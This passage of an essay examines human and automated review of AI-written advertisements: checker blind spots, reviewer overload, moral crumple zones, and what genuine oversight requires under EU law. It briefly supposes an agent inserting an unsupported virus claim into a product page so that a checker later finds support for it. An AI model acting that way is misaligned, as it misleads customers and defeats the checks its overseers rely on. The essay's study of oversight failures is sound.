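Reviewers accepted 75% of the software's findings about the product, but some may simply have agreed with it, and nobody knows how many of those scenes were really wrong. On a separate set of scenes that people had labelled without seeing the software's output, only 46% of its findings were correct, though the two sets may have had different shares of faulty scenes.

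The software was least useful for checking scripts. Reviewers marked a problem with the script in 88 reviews, and the software had found nothing in 60 of those. A business that let reviewers skip whatever the software passed would have missed most of these problems, including some unsupported claims.

A checker is likely to miss the same errors as the agent when it relies on the same information. For example, Agarwaal and colleagues note that many transcription programs write down the word expected from the script, which hides the mispronunciation they are supposed to detect. Their script checker compares claims with the product listing. Such a checker could catch the virus claim if the purifier's page did not mention viruses. But if an agent had already added the claim to the page, the checker would find support for it.

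Having a different model check the work may help only a little. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), which is about scientific papers, argues that models trained on similar data tend to make the same errors, whereas different people's errors partly cancel out. Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing* reported that one group at an industry meeting in May 2026 summed up the prevailing view as "An agent shouldn't evaluate its own work." Any model would still need the retailer's test results to judge the virus claim.

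High agreement with human reviewers is not good evidence that a checker works. Amazon's automated check agreed with people 89.57% of the time. A program that accepted all 150,000 advertisements would have stopped none of them, yet it would have agreed with the original reviewers 97% of the time.

### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system fails, blame can fall on the nearest human operator, even though that person had little real control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator protects the system and the organisation behind it. One of her cases is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to fly by hand in conditions they had rarely practised for.

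An account manager at an agency who reviewed 500 advertisements in an eight-hour day, with no breaks and no other work, would have about 58 seconds for each. Spending two minutes on each would take her almost 17 hours. If 1% of the advertisements broke a rule and she caught 40% of those, she would stop two a day and approve three, or about 60 in a month of 20 working days. If a customer complained about one of them, the agency could produce a log showing that she had approved it.

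The reviewer has more control than Elish's idea might suggest, because she can reject any advertisement. But she did not choose how many to review, cannot test a purifier and probably has no say in the agent's sales target. Her employer designed a job in which she was certain to approve bad advertisements, so it deserves most of the blame. She would deserve more if she could have opened the test report with one click and never did. Removing all personal responsibility could make review worse, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias varies with accountability.

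*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing a system wears down the skills needed to oversee it. A reviewer who has approved copy for two years without writing any may be slower to notice what is wrong with it.

Customers and regulators would normally pursue the companies, so the account manager is more likely to lose her job than to pay damages. Her approval could also hurt the companies by weakening any defence that nobody had seen the claim. A small retailer can be in much the same position as the account manager when a platform's terms require it to review everything the platform's tools generate.

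### What meaningful review needs

Advertising law has no general test for whether a person's review was genuine. The closest standard comes from data protection law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. According to European regulators' guidelines, token human review does not exempt a decision from this rule, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider the relevant data. *Better together*, an article on human oversight in EU law, adds that the EU's Court of Justice has connected fairness with human intervention, including in a case about the credit-scoring company Schufa.

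Few advertisements affect anyone seriously enough for that rule to apply. But an advertiser that offers its review process as proof of reasonable care should expect similar questions about how the process worked.

The business should limit the number of advertisements to what its reviewer has time to check. A reviewer who can read carefully for five hours a day can check 150 advertisements at two minutes each. The drop after 50 requests in Anthropic's experiment is a reason to split those hours into short sessions.

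She also needs the information to be able to disagree, including the evidence for each claim and any changes since the last approved version. Brinsa would add the expected effect of those changes. Presenting this clearly may not be enough. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display of an agent's assumptions and the task's requirements helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

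Authority means that the reviewer can reject an advertisement or pause the campaign without asking anyone, and that her manager will not hold the lost sales against her. The software must also wait for her decision.

The record should show what the account manager saw, how long she had it open, what she decided and why. It should include rejections, because a log with 10,000 approvals and no rejections suggests that nobody was reading. A record of 500 approvals a day would also help a court see that the agency, not the account manager, had made careful review impossible.

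Even a process with all of this may fail, and the only way to find out is to test it. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an article in The Parliament Magazine, argues that the EU should require such tests because people correct bad automated advice only some of the time. The purifier retailer could plant false advertisements in the manager's queue, as it would to test a checking agent, and block them from going live even if the manager approves them.
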